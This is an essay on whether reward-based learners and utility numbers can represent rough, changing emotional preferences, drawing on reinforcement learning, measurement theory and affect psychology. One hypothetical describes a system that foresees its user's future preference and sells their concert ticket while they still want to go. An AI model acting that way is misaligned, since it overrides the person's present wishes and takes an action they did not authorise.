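# Can Reward-Based Learners Represent Rough, Changing Emotional Preferences?

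## Feelings, rewards and what it means to represent one by the other

People often choose between options by how they feel about them. Someone with a free evening may, without calculating anything, like the idea of a concert a bit more than a walk, and a walk a lot more than staying in. Next week the same person may lean towards the walk. Judging how good or bad an option is by how one feels about it is called affective evaluation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, represents value with single numbers. So does expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Whether such numbers can represent a feeling of "a bit more", and what is lost when they do, is a question about psychology and measurement as much as about algorithms.

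The judgement about the evening is coarse, since the person can tell apart only a few grades, such as "a bit more" and "a lot more". It is also fluctuating, because it differs between occasions even when the options described are the same. If a different band plays next week, the option has changed, so a new feeling about it is not a fluctuation. Finally, the judgement is pre-numerical, because the person ranks the options or expresses the preference in words and assigns no number at the time, even if an app later asks for stars.

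A preference can be coarse, fluctuating or pre-numerical without being the other two. A guest who gives the same hotel three stars out of five every summer makes a coarse judgement that is steady and numerical from the start. A collector who names, to the cent, the most she would pay for a print, but names a different sum each morning, has a preference that fluctuates without being coarse or pre-numerical. A listener may have a pre-numerical preference that is neither coarse nor fluctuating, ranking forty songs in the same order every time, with no ties, and never thinking of a number. Addressing one property may therefore leave the others unchanged. For example, a finer rating form does not stop moods from changing.

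According to *Emotion and reasoning in human decision making* (2019), a person's utility may have several dimensions, the reward value along each may fluctuate, and the random firing of neurons adds noise to the decision itself. The switch from concert to walk could therefore reflect a change in how the person values the two options, or noise in the decision while those values stayed the same.

### Reward, return, learned value and policy

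At each time step a reinforcement learner receives one number from its environment, the reward. Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of their textbook on the subject (2018), define the learner's task as maximising the total of these numbers over the long run. That total is the return. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives third adds only 8.1 to the return. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state.

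The agent cannot see a return before it acts, so most methods estimate it. The estimate of the return to expect from a state or action is the learned value, V, and the simplest way to improve it is the update

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the step size, is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 4, the reward is 6 and α is 0.1. The estimate was too low by 2, the agent corrects a tenth of the error, and V becomes 4.2. In this form V estimates a single reward, which is the whole return only if nothing follows. Where the action leads on to another state, the agent puts r + γV′ in the place of r, with V′ the learned value of that next state. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese with a reward of 1. The learned value of the sound rises, though nobody can eat a sound.

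The step size, α, determines how long past rewards affect V. If α shrinks as 1/n at the nth reward, V is the plain average of all rewards so far, and it settles. If α stays at 0.1, the latest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081, and V never fully settles. Sutton and Barto recommend a constant step size for environments that change. The learned value of the same option may therefore change from week to week, much as a feeling does. But this update changes V only when a reward arrives, whereas a person can lose interest in concerts without going to one.

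It is unclear which of these quantities the feeling about the concert should match. Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to "a more refined and farsighted judgment" of how pleased we are with a situation. On that analogy, the enjoyment during the concert is the reward, and the feeling beforehand, which decides how the evening is spent, is closer to a learned value. The forum post *Emotional valence vs RL reward* instead links feeling to reward. It proposes that a pleasant state is one in which positive reward keeps arriving, much as a video-game character keeps losing health while standing in lava. Its author offered this as brainstorming and later withdrew the assumption that people maximise the expected sum of future rewards. One of the post's own examples is evidence against equating feeling with any single quantity: a person can feel an urge to snack and know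 that the snack will make their mood worse. The urge and the later mood are both feelings, but they would have to be different quantities in the learner.

The agent also needs a way to choose actions from its learned values. Under one common rule, it usually takes the action with the highest learned value, but with a small probability ε it picks at random among all the actions. With three options and ε = 0.1, the top option has a probability of about 0.93 and each of the others about 0.03, however large its lead. The policy therefore preserves which option ranks first but not preference strength, meaning how much more the agent values one option than another. Some methods don't learn values at all. Evolutionary methods, for instance, try out whole policies, keep those that collect the most reward and vary them at random.

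### Expected utility and the arithmetic of scales

Expected-utility theory starts from outcomes and their probabilities. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred prospects have higher expected numbers, and the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given A times the utility of o. Such numbers exist only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a case with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. Let getting wet have a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry and unburdened 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. Now let the three utilities be 2, 4 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet taking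 the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, and the advice has reversed.

Using the formula therefore requires numbers that carry more than order. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual classification of scales, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. The classification sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Three of its four types matter here; the fourth, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels.

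| Scale | What the numbers carry | Harmless changes | Meaningful arithmetic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any that keep the order | Comparing two numbers, finding the middle one | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Also comparing differences and averages | Temperature in Celsius |
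| Ratio | The same, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Also comparing ratios | Length in metres |

An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of that scale is a convention. Ratings are harder to interpret, because when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may differ in size from the step from 6 to 7. Anyone who averages the ratings assumes that the steps are equal.

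A reinforcement learner's value estimates are weighted averages of rewards, so an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies directly. Suppose one action yields a reward of 2 or 4 equally often, and another yields 0 or 5 equally often. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the agent comes to favour the first action. If the rewards represented only an order of preference, replacing 5 with 10 would change nothing, but it raises the second average to 5 and the agent would favour the second action instead.

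Decision theorists usually use gambles to work out how much more someone prefers one option to another. In the same encyclopedia entry, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method gives exact values but requires an exact probability, which someone who likes a concert "a bit more" than a walk may not be able to name.

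Reward is more demanding still in one respect, because adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent should do. If the agent can prolong a task, for example, an extra point per step may make delaying the better choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a preference meets the paper's conditions, the only way to change the reward function without changing the preference it expresses is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, as on a ratio scale.

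### Describing a judgement and producing it

An assignment of numbers represents a set of judgements when relations among the numbers match relations among the judgements. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe this as recoding observations in familiar mathematical structures, and they think it promising wherever people have a clear sense of "greater than". Any three descending numbers can represent the order of concert, walk and staying in. To represent the whole judgement, the gap between walk and staying in must also be larger than the gap between concert and walk. Infinitely many assignments still meet both conditions, and the judgement doesn't determine which one to use.

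A successful numerical representation describes a person's preferences but leaves open whether anything like the numbers was at work in the person. In decision theory, the step from "can be represented as having a utility function" to "has one" is called the Reality Condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to it, which it credits to Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg. The same preferences that fit an expected-utility maximiser also fit someone who follows a different rule and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, so the fit alone cannot show which description is true. A commenter in the forum debate *Against utility functions* similarly distinguishes a utility function, which is a mathematical structure, from an agent that checks its actions against a stored copy of one, which is a particular machine.

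Some reinforcement learners do work this way. They store V, look it up and take the action with the highest entry, so the numbers produce the choice. We can't assume the same of the person with the free evening. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* observes that a cardinal conception of value, in which amounts count, presupposes judgement by rating, in which each object gets its own number, whereas the judgement about the concert is a comparison.

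### Whose evaluations?

The question in the title can mean either whether an agent trained by reward can itself have coarse, fluctuating, pre-numerical evaluations, or whether a reward-based system can learn and respect such evaluations in a person. Bowling and colleagues make a similar distinction between "subjective goals", where the agent that maximises reward also holds the preferences, and "objective goals", where the preferences belong to a designer who supplies the signal and may observe more than the agent does. Their mathematics covers both settings, but the answers to the two questions can still differ, because a music service could predict someone's rough likings very well without liking anything itself.

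A system can learn about a person's feelings only from their reports and behaviour. A common approach is to use people's judgements to train a reward model, which assigns a reward to a response or a piece of behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. If someone much prefers walking to staying in, but only because it eases a bad back, a system that has learned "walks are good" will recommend a walk on a day when walking hurts. Respecting someone's preferences also takes more than predicting them accurately. A system might foresee that its user will prefer a walk to a concert by Thursday, and sell their ticket on Wednesday while they still want to go.

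For the agent's own evaluations, the answer depends on what a feeling is, and psychologists disagree. Shenhav's *The affective gradient hypothesis* describes five views. Feelings may be a by-product of values that the mind computes without them, the experiences from which it learns those values, one of several inputs to a choice, or the drivers of a "hot" system that competes with a cooler one. Shenhav defends the fifth view, that feelings are the only value that drives motivated behaviour. If feelings are a by-product, an artificial agent could match the person's choices every evening and lack anything that corresponds to the feeling. If Shenhav is right, "cold" value estimates do not motivate people. Shenhav adds that affect varies along several dimensions, such as pleasantness and arousal, and that a person can be both excited and anxious about the same event. A single reward can represent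 only some sum of these feelings, which hides the mixture.

Anyone looking for an evaluation inside a trained agent can easily confuse the reward, the learned value and the contents of the trained network. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a minimal example. A small neural network chooses between a left and a right arm. Going left earns a reward of 1, and training by a method that adjusts the policy directly teaches the network always to go left. After training stops, someone swaps the rewards, so that going left now earns 0. The network still goes left because its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, have not changed. It need not contain any estimate of the reward for going left. It contains a disposition to go left, and calling that a liking for left would require a further argument.

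In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher TurnTrout argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. This does not imply that the robot comes to care about reward, or that the reward measures how much the robot values a clean floor. TurnTrout later stressed that the claim about the agent's motivations concerns the reward signal itself. The essay covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. In 2025 TurnTrout conceded that a language model may well have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, because it has read a great deal about rewards before any reinforcement learning begins. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far the reward differs from what the network represents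 in a given system.

De Font-Reaulx proposes a similar separation for people. On this account, a reward signal is evidence about a quantity the mind tries to estimate, just as the signal from the retina is evidence about distance. The mind can then change its estimate by inference alone. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they received no reward in between.

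## Emotions as rough evaluations of options: the psychological evidence

Psychologists broadly agree that emotions evaluate things, but they disagree about what goes into the evaluation. *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham's review of experiments from several disciplines, begins by separating feelings according to their source. An integral feeling is a response to the option itself, real or imagined, like the pleasure of picturing a concert when deciding whether to go. An incidental feeling comes from something else, such as a bad day at work, but is present when the person decides. People often mistake one kind of feeling for the other.

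### What goes into a feeling and what comes out

In appraisal theory, which Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer developed in different versions, a specific emotion results from how a person interprets a situation's meaning for their own well-being. People often make this judgement quickly and without noticing. Scherer divides it into a series of checks: whether the event matters, how it affects the person's goals, whether they can cope with it and whether it fits their standards. A student who faces an exam they can't prepare for feels fear, while a student whose teacher moved the exam without notice feels anger. Both emotions are negative evaluations, but they contain different information about the situation.

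Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed a simpler process called feelings as information. People ask themselves how they feel about something and treat their current feeling as the answer, even when something else caused it. In Schwarz and Clore's 1983 study, people surveyed on a sunny day reported more satisfaction with their lives than people surveyed on a rainy day. According to Pham, people usually stop making such mistakes once they notice where the feeling comes from. Strong emotions tend to have obvious causes, so people misattribute them less often. People can also misread arousal. Someone who is agitated for an unrelated reason tends to judge an option more extremely, apparently because they mistake the agitation for strong feelings about the option.

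Paul Slovic and his colleagues describe an affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it, instead of studying its merits. If nuclear power feels bad to someone, they will tend to think it both dangerous and of little use, although a dangerous technology can be very useful. In an experiment from 2000, Finucane, Slovic and two co-authors raised the apparent risk of a hazard and found that people then judged its benefits to be lower. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in two studies, and *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies. A single feeling behind both judgements would explain this, but so would a belief that dangerous technologies cost too much to make safe,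 which involves no feeling.

According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly, the person's bodily reaction becomes linked to that kind of option. When a similar option comes up later, part of the reaction returns and marks the option as bad, often before the person can say why. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1997 with a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did not, and they kept choosing those decks. On this account, past outcomes determine whether an option is marked as good or bad, much as past rewards determine the value a reinforcement learner assigns to it.

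In 2001, George Loewenstein and three colleagues published a related account of danger, called "risk as feelings." People facing a risk estimate how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and they also have an immediate reaction, such as dread. This reaction depends on things the estimate leaves out, including how vivid an outcome is and how soon it could happen. The reaction produces an urge to act. When the urge conflicts with the estimate, people often follow the urge, as when a traveller drives despite knowing that flying is safer.

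### One verdict or several: fear and anger

The affect heuristic treats feelings only as good or bad, whereas appraisal theory distinguishes between emotions that are equally unpleasant. Fear and anger make a good test because both feel bad but otherwise differ greatly. Angry people tend to feel certain about what happened and able to do something about it, while frightened people tend to feel uncertain and not in control. In their appraisal-tendency framework, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that each emotion leads people to see unrelated events as they see the problem that caused it, until that problem is gone.

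In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. In one test, people chose between two programmes against a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. The researchers described the choice in terms of gains for some people and losses for others, and angry people were more willing to gamble under both wordings.

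Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans. They had reasons to doubt the earlier statistics. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually look for one below 0.05. Lu and colleagues point out that the original results included values of 0.055 and 0.08, which Lerner and Keltner defended as one-sided tests. One original study had also sorted people into purely fearful and purely angry groups, whereas the replication used each person's full score.

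The replication reproduced only some of the original results. Fear and anger were again associated with different levels of optimism about future events in general, positive events and ambiguous events. The predictions failed for negative events and for risk preference, the willingness to gamble. Lu and colleagues also tested hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with little certainty or control. If certainty and control are what matter, hopeful people should judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do, but the data did not support this. Chambers (2024), who oversaw the peer review, gave the recommendation the heading "Mixed evidence".

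The finding that replicated concerns how likely events seem, which corresponds to the probabilities P in the formula for expected utility. The finding that failed to replicate, a difference in how people choose when they know the odds, would be closer to the utilities U. A fearful person and an angry person may therefore dislike an option equally but expect different results from it. A single good-to-bad number would then miss part of the emotion, but that part could belong with the person's beliefs about the world. There is also some evidence that emotions affect value itself. Pham cites an experiment by Lerner, Small and Loewenstein in which people who felt disgusted placed less value on possessions unrelated to what disgusted them. Disgust signals that something should be got rid of, which would explain the result, though plain unpleasantness might have lowered their valuations too.

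All this evidence also concerns emotions people brought with them, either as a lasting disposition or from an unrelated event. These studies did not test how many dimensions an integral feeling about a concert has.

### How feelings respond to quantity

Two concerts are normally worth more than one, so a measure of value should respond to quantity. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) compared how much quantity matters when people value things by feeling and by calculation. In one experiment, people said what they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs, after either describing their feelings about emotionally charged topics or solving numerical problems. The number of CDs made less difference to the price after the emotional task. Likewise, people's willingness to donate to endangered pandas depended less on their number when the researchers described the animals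 in an emotionally rich way.

Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that when people rely on feeling, value is "nearly a step function of scope", or quantity. Value is zero when there are no CDs, jumps as soon as there are any, and hardly rises after that. When people calculate, the relationship between value and quantity is closer to a straight line.

In 2021 Feldman and Tam repeated one of the studies, which compared music books, the emotionally rich good, with cash. They registered their work as *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the effect sizes as eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that an effect accounts for. It was 0.02 in the original (90 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.05) and 0.01 in the replication (0.003 to 0.03). The database records the outcome as mixed,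 but Feldman and Tam describe their result as support because monetary value again mattered less for books than for cash. However, an effect that accounts for one or two per cent of the variation is compatible with people responding to quantity a good deal under both conditions.

The shape of the curve is less certain than its direction. In *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) object that each person in this line of research typically sees only one of two quantities. Researchers compare the average price for five items with the average price for ten, assume that zero items are worth zero, and draw a curve through the three points, so the data don't show any one person's curve. Someone who sees only the set of ten CDs may also have little idea whether ten is a lot. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later framework by Hsee and Zhang, sets out when people respond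 to differences in an amount they care about. It grew out of cases in which people's preferences reversed depending on whether they saw options together or separately. Seeing one quantity at a time can't explain the whole effect, because this was true of both the feeling group and the calculation group, but it can make both groups look less sensitive to quantity than they would be in a shop.

### Do feelings rank or rate?

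In *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* (2015), Pham and three co-authors explain this insensitivity to quantity by proposing that feelings evolved to settle choices such as whether to fight or flee, where it is enough to know which option is better. In such a choice, whether the animal ahead is a lion or a warthog matters more than whether there are one or two lions. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this evolutionary claim. Their six studies test the psychological claim that people who evaluate by feeling think more about how options rank, and less about amounts, than people who evaluate by calculation.

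The first study involved 539 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They imagined judging six pictured items on two qualities, one more emotional and one more analytical. They would rank the items on one quality, with no ties allowed, and rate them on the other. Of the 231 people who saw faces, 59.6 per cent preferred to rank attractiveness and rate intelligence, and 28.3 per cent preferred the reverse. Of the 141 who saw dishes, 56.0 per cent preferred to rank tastiness and rate ease of preparation, and 39.7 per cent preferred the reverse. Of the 167 who saw products, 55.2 per cent preferred to rank coolness and rate usefulness, and 39.5 per cent preferred the reverse.

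The pattern is consistent, but the question did not separate two preferences. People who strongly wanted to score products for usefulness, and did not care how they judged coolness, would have given the same answer as people who wanted to rank products by coolness.

In the second study, 92 people both ranked and rated six faces, then chose the method that fitted better. Ranking was chosen by 59.5 per cent of those who judged attractiveness and 36.4 per cent of those who judged intelligence. It is doubtful how much of this gap was due to feeling, because the difference in how far the two groups said they relied on emotion (4.89 for attractiveness and 4.31 for intelligence, on a seven-point scale) was not significant on its own. A follow-up with 155 people asked everyone the same question, how popular six pictured people were, and told participants to go by either feeling or logic. Instructions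 to use feeling made ranking more popular, but fewer than half of the people who received them chose it (46.1 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent of the logic group).

The third study tested the effect of smell, which has close anatomical links to emotion. The researchers hid scented candles in one of two identical rooms and asked 99 students to either rank or rate six pictured pastries by how appetising they were. Students who ranked the pastries were more confident in their judgements with the smell of baking than without it, at 5.75 against 4.97 on a seven-point scale. Among students who rated them, confidence was 5.07 with the smell and 5.32 without, a difference well within chance. A follow-up with 216 people compared vivid colour photographs of bread with black-and-white ones instead of varying the smell, and gave similar results. However, confidence is an indirect measure, because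 a pleasant smell could make people surer of a ranking without changing how they arrived at it.

The fourth study is more informative about the process because nobody had to rank anything at the start. Students saw twelve photographs of people of the opposite sex, arranged in three rows of four, and scored each from 0 to 100. One group scored how excited they would be to go for a drink with the person, and the other scored how effective it would be to work with the person on a class assignment. The researchers analysed the answers of 130 students. They expected students who compared the faces with one another to score them in their own order rather than row by row.

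The correlation between scoring order and screen order, which would be 1 for someone who read along the rows, was 0.58 for dates and 0.76 for teammates. The correlation between scoring order and the student's own ranking was 0.135 for dates and slightly negative for teammates. Students who had judged dates were also better at remembering where their three favourites had been on the screen. When they later had to put their second, third and fourth choices back in order, they placed an average of 2.03 correctly, against 1.62 for students who had judged teammates.

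These differences are consistent with people comparing prospective dates more than prospective teammates. The two groups took about the same time and recognised the faces equally well, so the dating group was not simply paying more attention. But students may notice an attractive face first, then score it early and remember its position better without comparing it with the others. Most students in both groups also largely followed the on-screen order when scoring, and all of them were able to express their feelings on a scale of 0 to 100.

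### Five DVDs or ten

The fifth study connects ranking to insensitivity to quantity. Online, 815 people judged faces, dishes and gadgets on either the emotional or the analytical qualities from the first study. Some ranked the items, some rated them, and a control group judged them only in their heads. They all then imagined a friend was selling a bundle of 5 or 10 DVDs of Oscar-winning films, and stated the most they would pay. The last column below divides the average price for 10 by the average price for 5. A step function would give 1, and a price proportional to the number of DVDs would give 2.

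| How people judged the first items | Qualities they judged | Price for 5 | Price for 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their heads (control) | Emotional | $24.16 | $37.45 | 1.55 |
| In their heads (control) | Analytical | $24.91 | $58.79 | 2.36 |
| By ranking | Emotional | $26.66 | $38.56 | 1.45 |
| By ranking | Analytical | $28.21 | $43.35 | 1.54 |
| By rating | Emotional | $23.82 | $44.30 | 1.86 |
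| By rating | Analytical | $23.72 | $46.10 | 1.94 |

In the control condition, doubling the bundle raised the price by $13.29 after the emotional task and by $33.88 after the analytical one. Practice in ranking made both groups rather insensitive to quantity, while practice in rating brought both groups' prices close to proportional to quantity. Pham's team reason that if practice in ranking or rating overrides the effect of feeling, feeling probably works through a tendency to rank.

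People who calculate should pay about twice as much for ten DVDs as for five, or somewhat less than twice if they have little time to watch them. The analytical group, which served as the control, offered 2.36 times as much, which is hard to explain as good calculation. Much of the difference between the analytical and emotional groups depends on that one average, which came from 58 people whose answers varied widely (standard deviation $36.18). The emotional group's ratio of 1.55 is also well above the ratio of 1 expected if people responded only to whether DVDs were offered and not to how many.

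A sixth study, with 1,309 people, used the same first stage to examine how comparison affects feelings. People imagined winning $25 on a coin toss that would otherwise have paid either $15 or $50, and rated how they felt from 1 (extremely disappointed) to 7 (extremely elated). In the control condition, ratings fell from 6.68 when the alternative was $15 to 4.84 when it was $50 after the emotional task, and from 6.31 to 5.15 after the analytical task. Practice in ranking again made people more responsive to the comparison than practice in rating did. Since the prize was always $25, a number that represented these feelings would have to depend on both what the person got and what else could have happened.

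### How much the studies support

The crucial effects in the last two studies are small. The number of DVDs accounted for 14.5 per cent of the variation in prices, but the explanation in terms of ranking depends on the combined effect of quantity, type of quality and method of judging, which accounted for 0.8 per cent. The corresponding figure in the coin-toss study was 0.5 per cent. Pham's team attributed this to a noisy online sample and subtle priming, since judging gadgets for coolness is a weak way of making someone price DVDs by feeling. That is plausible, but such subtle priming also makes it hard to know whether it changed people's reliance on feeling or something else.

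Several results are also close to the usual threshold of significance. The test of how well students put their favourites back in order gave a chi-square of 3.79, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.052, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The laboratory results were stronger. In the scent study, the interaction of scent and method accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in confidence, and the difference in scoring order between dates and teammates accounted for nearly 10 per cent.

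All six studies used hypothetical situations, and most of the participants were American online workers or university students. Pham's team mention a field study at a commercial speed-dating event, where judgements of attractiveness were again more ordinal than judgements of intelligence, but they give no figures. They also tested a rival explanation, that emotion uses up mental resources and leaves too few for working out amounts. If so, emotional judgements should take consistently longer or shorter than other judgements, but they found no consistent difference across six studies in which they measured time.

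Pham's team claim that feelings are more ordinal than calculation, not that they are purely ordinal. People in the emotional conditions still paid more for ten DVDs than for five, and they still gave dates scores out of 100, so they had some information about amounts. This matters for the person who likes a walk "a lot more" than staying in, because purely ordinal feelings could express only "more".

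Ordinal preferences can still be fine-grained, as with the listener who has forty ranked songs. The studies show that emotional evaluations tend to be ordinal, but none of them counted how many grades of liking people can tell apart. Feelings may even produce more consistent orders than calculation does. Pham's team cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which emotional preferences were more often transitive, meaning that people who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. If preferences are not transitive, no assignment of numbers can represent even their order.

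### When order bends the value curve

If people value things partly by their rank, insensitivity to quantity is only one of the possible results. Schley, de Langhe and Long worked this out with range–frequency theory, an older account of how people judge magnitudes. For N options that differ in one amount x, the theory gives the value of each option, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

V = (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1) + w × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

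The first part depends only on the option's rank, counting the smallest as 1. The second depends only on how far its amount lies along the range. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second part counts. For example, a tablet might come with 64, 128 or 256 gigabytes of storage. The middle option is second of three, so its rank gives it 0.5, but it lies only a third of the way along the range. With w at 0.5, its value is about 0.42. The step from 64 to 128 then seems worth more per gigabyte than the step from 128 to 256, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal value. If the middle option had 192 gigabytes, its value would be about 0.58, and the later gigabytes would seem worth more than the earlier ones.

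Schley and colleagues found both patterns. In their first study, 538 people said what they would pay for three sizes of pizza. When the sizes were 10, 12 and 18 inches, the middle pizza was 25 per cent of the way along the size range, and people priced it 37 per cent of the way along their price range. When the sizes were 10, 16 and 18 inches, the middle pizza was 75 per cent of the way along, and people priced it at 59 per cent. Each inch below the middle size therefore added more to the price than each inch above it in the first set, and less in the second. Labels that drew attention to order, such as "small", "medium" and "large", moved the two prices closer to halfway, to 41 and 52 per cent. With evenly spaced sizes the labels made no difference, as the formula predicts.

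People relied more on an option's rank when they had to judge quickly. In a study of printers with speeds of 10, 15 and 30 pages per minute, people priced the middle printer 35 per cent of the way along their price range without time pressure and 42 per cent with it. Time pressure had no effect when the same printers were described as taking 6, 4 and 2 seconds per page, which are evenly spaced. In another study, people named the payment they would want for answering surveys of different lengths, with real invitations at stake. Among people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the payments rose more linearly with survey length.

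Schley and colleagues interpret these results to mean that System 1, which is fast, effortless and often emotional thinking, compares options by their order, while working out the distances between them requires System 2, which is slow and deliberate. However, they varied time pressure, labels and the number of features to consider, not feeling itself, and they rely on the studies by Pham's team for the link between emotion and order. The spacing of the options also had much larger effects (0.81 to 2.47 standard deviations) than the style of thinking (0.29 to 0.51).

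The pizza study is a reason to be careful about inferring a utility function from what people say they would pay. The same customer's prices would suggest that extra inches matter less and less if the menu offers 10, 12 and 18 inches, but more and more if it offers 10, 16 and 18, even if the customer's appetite hasn't changed.

Comparison can also blur the difference between a small advantage and a large one. *Positive Contrast Scope Insensitivity* (Voichek and Novemsky, 2024) found that a product becomes more attractive when shoppers see it next to a worse one, but the size of this boost depends relatively little on how much better the product is.

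## Coarse: turning "a bit more" and "a lot more" into numbers

We can calculate how much "a bit more" and "a lot more" narrow down the values. On an interval scale, we can set staying in at 0 and the concert at 1, which leaves only the value of the walk, w, unknown. If we know only the order, w could be anywhere between 0 and 1. But the walk is a lot better than staying in, and the concert is only a bit better than the walk, so w is larger than 1 − w. That means w is above 0.5, which rules out half the range.

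Suppose the person can choose between a certain walk and a ticket in a draw for the concert, with an evening at home if the ticket loses. Assume for now that w is also the walk's utility. A ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.5, so the walk is better. A ticket with a 70 per cent chance has an expected utility of 0.7, which is better than the walk if w is 0.6 but worse if w is 0.9. The person's words fit both values of w, so they don't determine the choice here or for any other chance between 50 and 100 per cent.

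A reinforcement learner needs a definite number. Suppose a programmer counts "a bit" as one point and "a lot" as two. Staying in then gets 0 points, the walk 2 and the concert 3, so w is 0.67, and an agent that maximises its average reward takes the 70 per cent ticket. If "a lot" counts as four points, w is 0.8 and the agent chooses the walk. The person said the same thing in both cases, so the programmer's coding determined the agent's choice. Anyone who trains a reward model on graded labels has to choose such a coding or find a method that doesn't require one.

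Extra options would help here, but extra grades would not, because three options have only two neighbouring gaps and ordered grades can establish only which gap is larger. Suppose the person also ranks a film and a board game between the walk and staying in. There are now four gaps, which add up to 1. If the gap between concert and walk is the smallest, it is less than a quarter, so w is above 0.75 and the walk beats the 70 per cent ticket. If that gap is the largest, it is more than a quarter, so w is below 0.75.

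### When ordered differences give an interval scale

For much of the twentieth century, most economists thought comparisons of preference strength had no place in economics. The economist Lionel Robbins said that he could judge that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* treats this as a problem for ordinalism, the view that only the order of utilities means anything, and answers, following Oskar Lange, that choices reveal only a ranking. Robbins could choose the Rembrandt over the Holbein, but no choice would show by how much he preferred it. Yet Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) recount in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* that Franz Alt and others had shown by the 1930s that judgements of preference strength can yield more than an order, if one accepts them as evidence.

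The judgements have to meet certain conditions. The standard treatment is the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, which calls the theory "difference measurement". If someone's comparisons of differences satisfy its axioms, there is an interval scale v such that v(a) − v(b) is larger than v(c) − v(d) exactly when the person prefers a to b more strongly than c to d. *Basic Measurement Theory*, an earlier handbook chapter by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, lists seven conditions that give the same result. Below, A − B stands for how much better A is than B, and it is negative if A is worse.

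| Condition | What it requires | Can "a bit" and "a lot" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | For differences p, q and r: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | Yes |
| Comparability | The person can compare any two differences | No, because two differences may share a grade |
| Exchange | If A − B ≤ C − D, then A − C ≤ B − D | Only if sharing a grade does not mean being equal |
| Reversal | If A − B ≤ C − D, then D − C ≤ B − A | Yes |
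| Midpoints | Any two options have a third exactly halfway between them | No |
| Fine steps | A larger difference can shrink slightly, by a change of option, and still be at least as large as a smaller one | No |
| Archimedean condition | Equal steps, each no bigger than any given difference, can cover any larger difference | No, because the grades do not identify equal steps |

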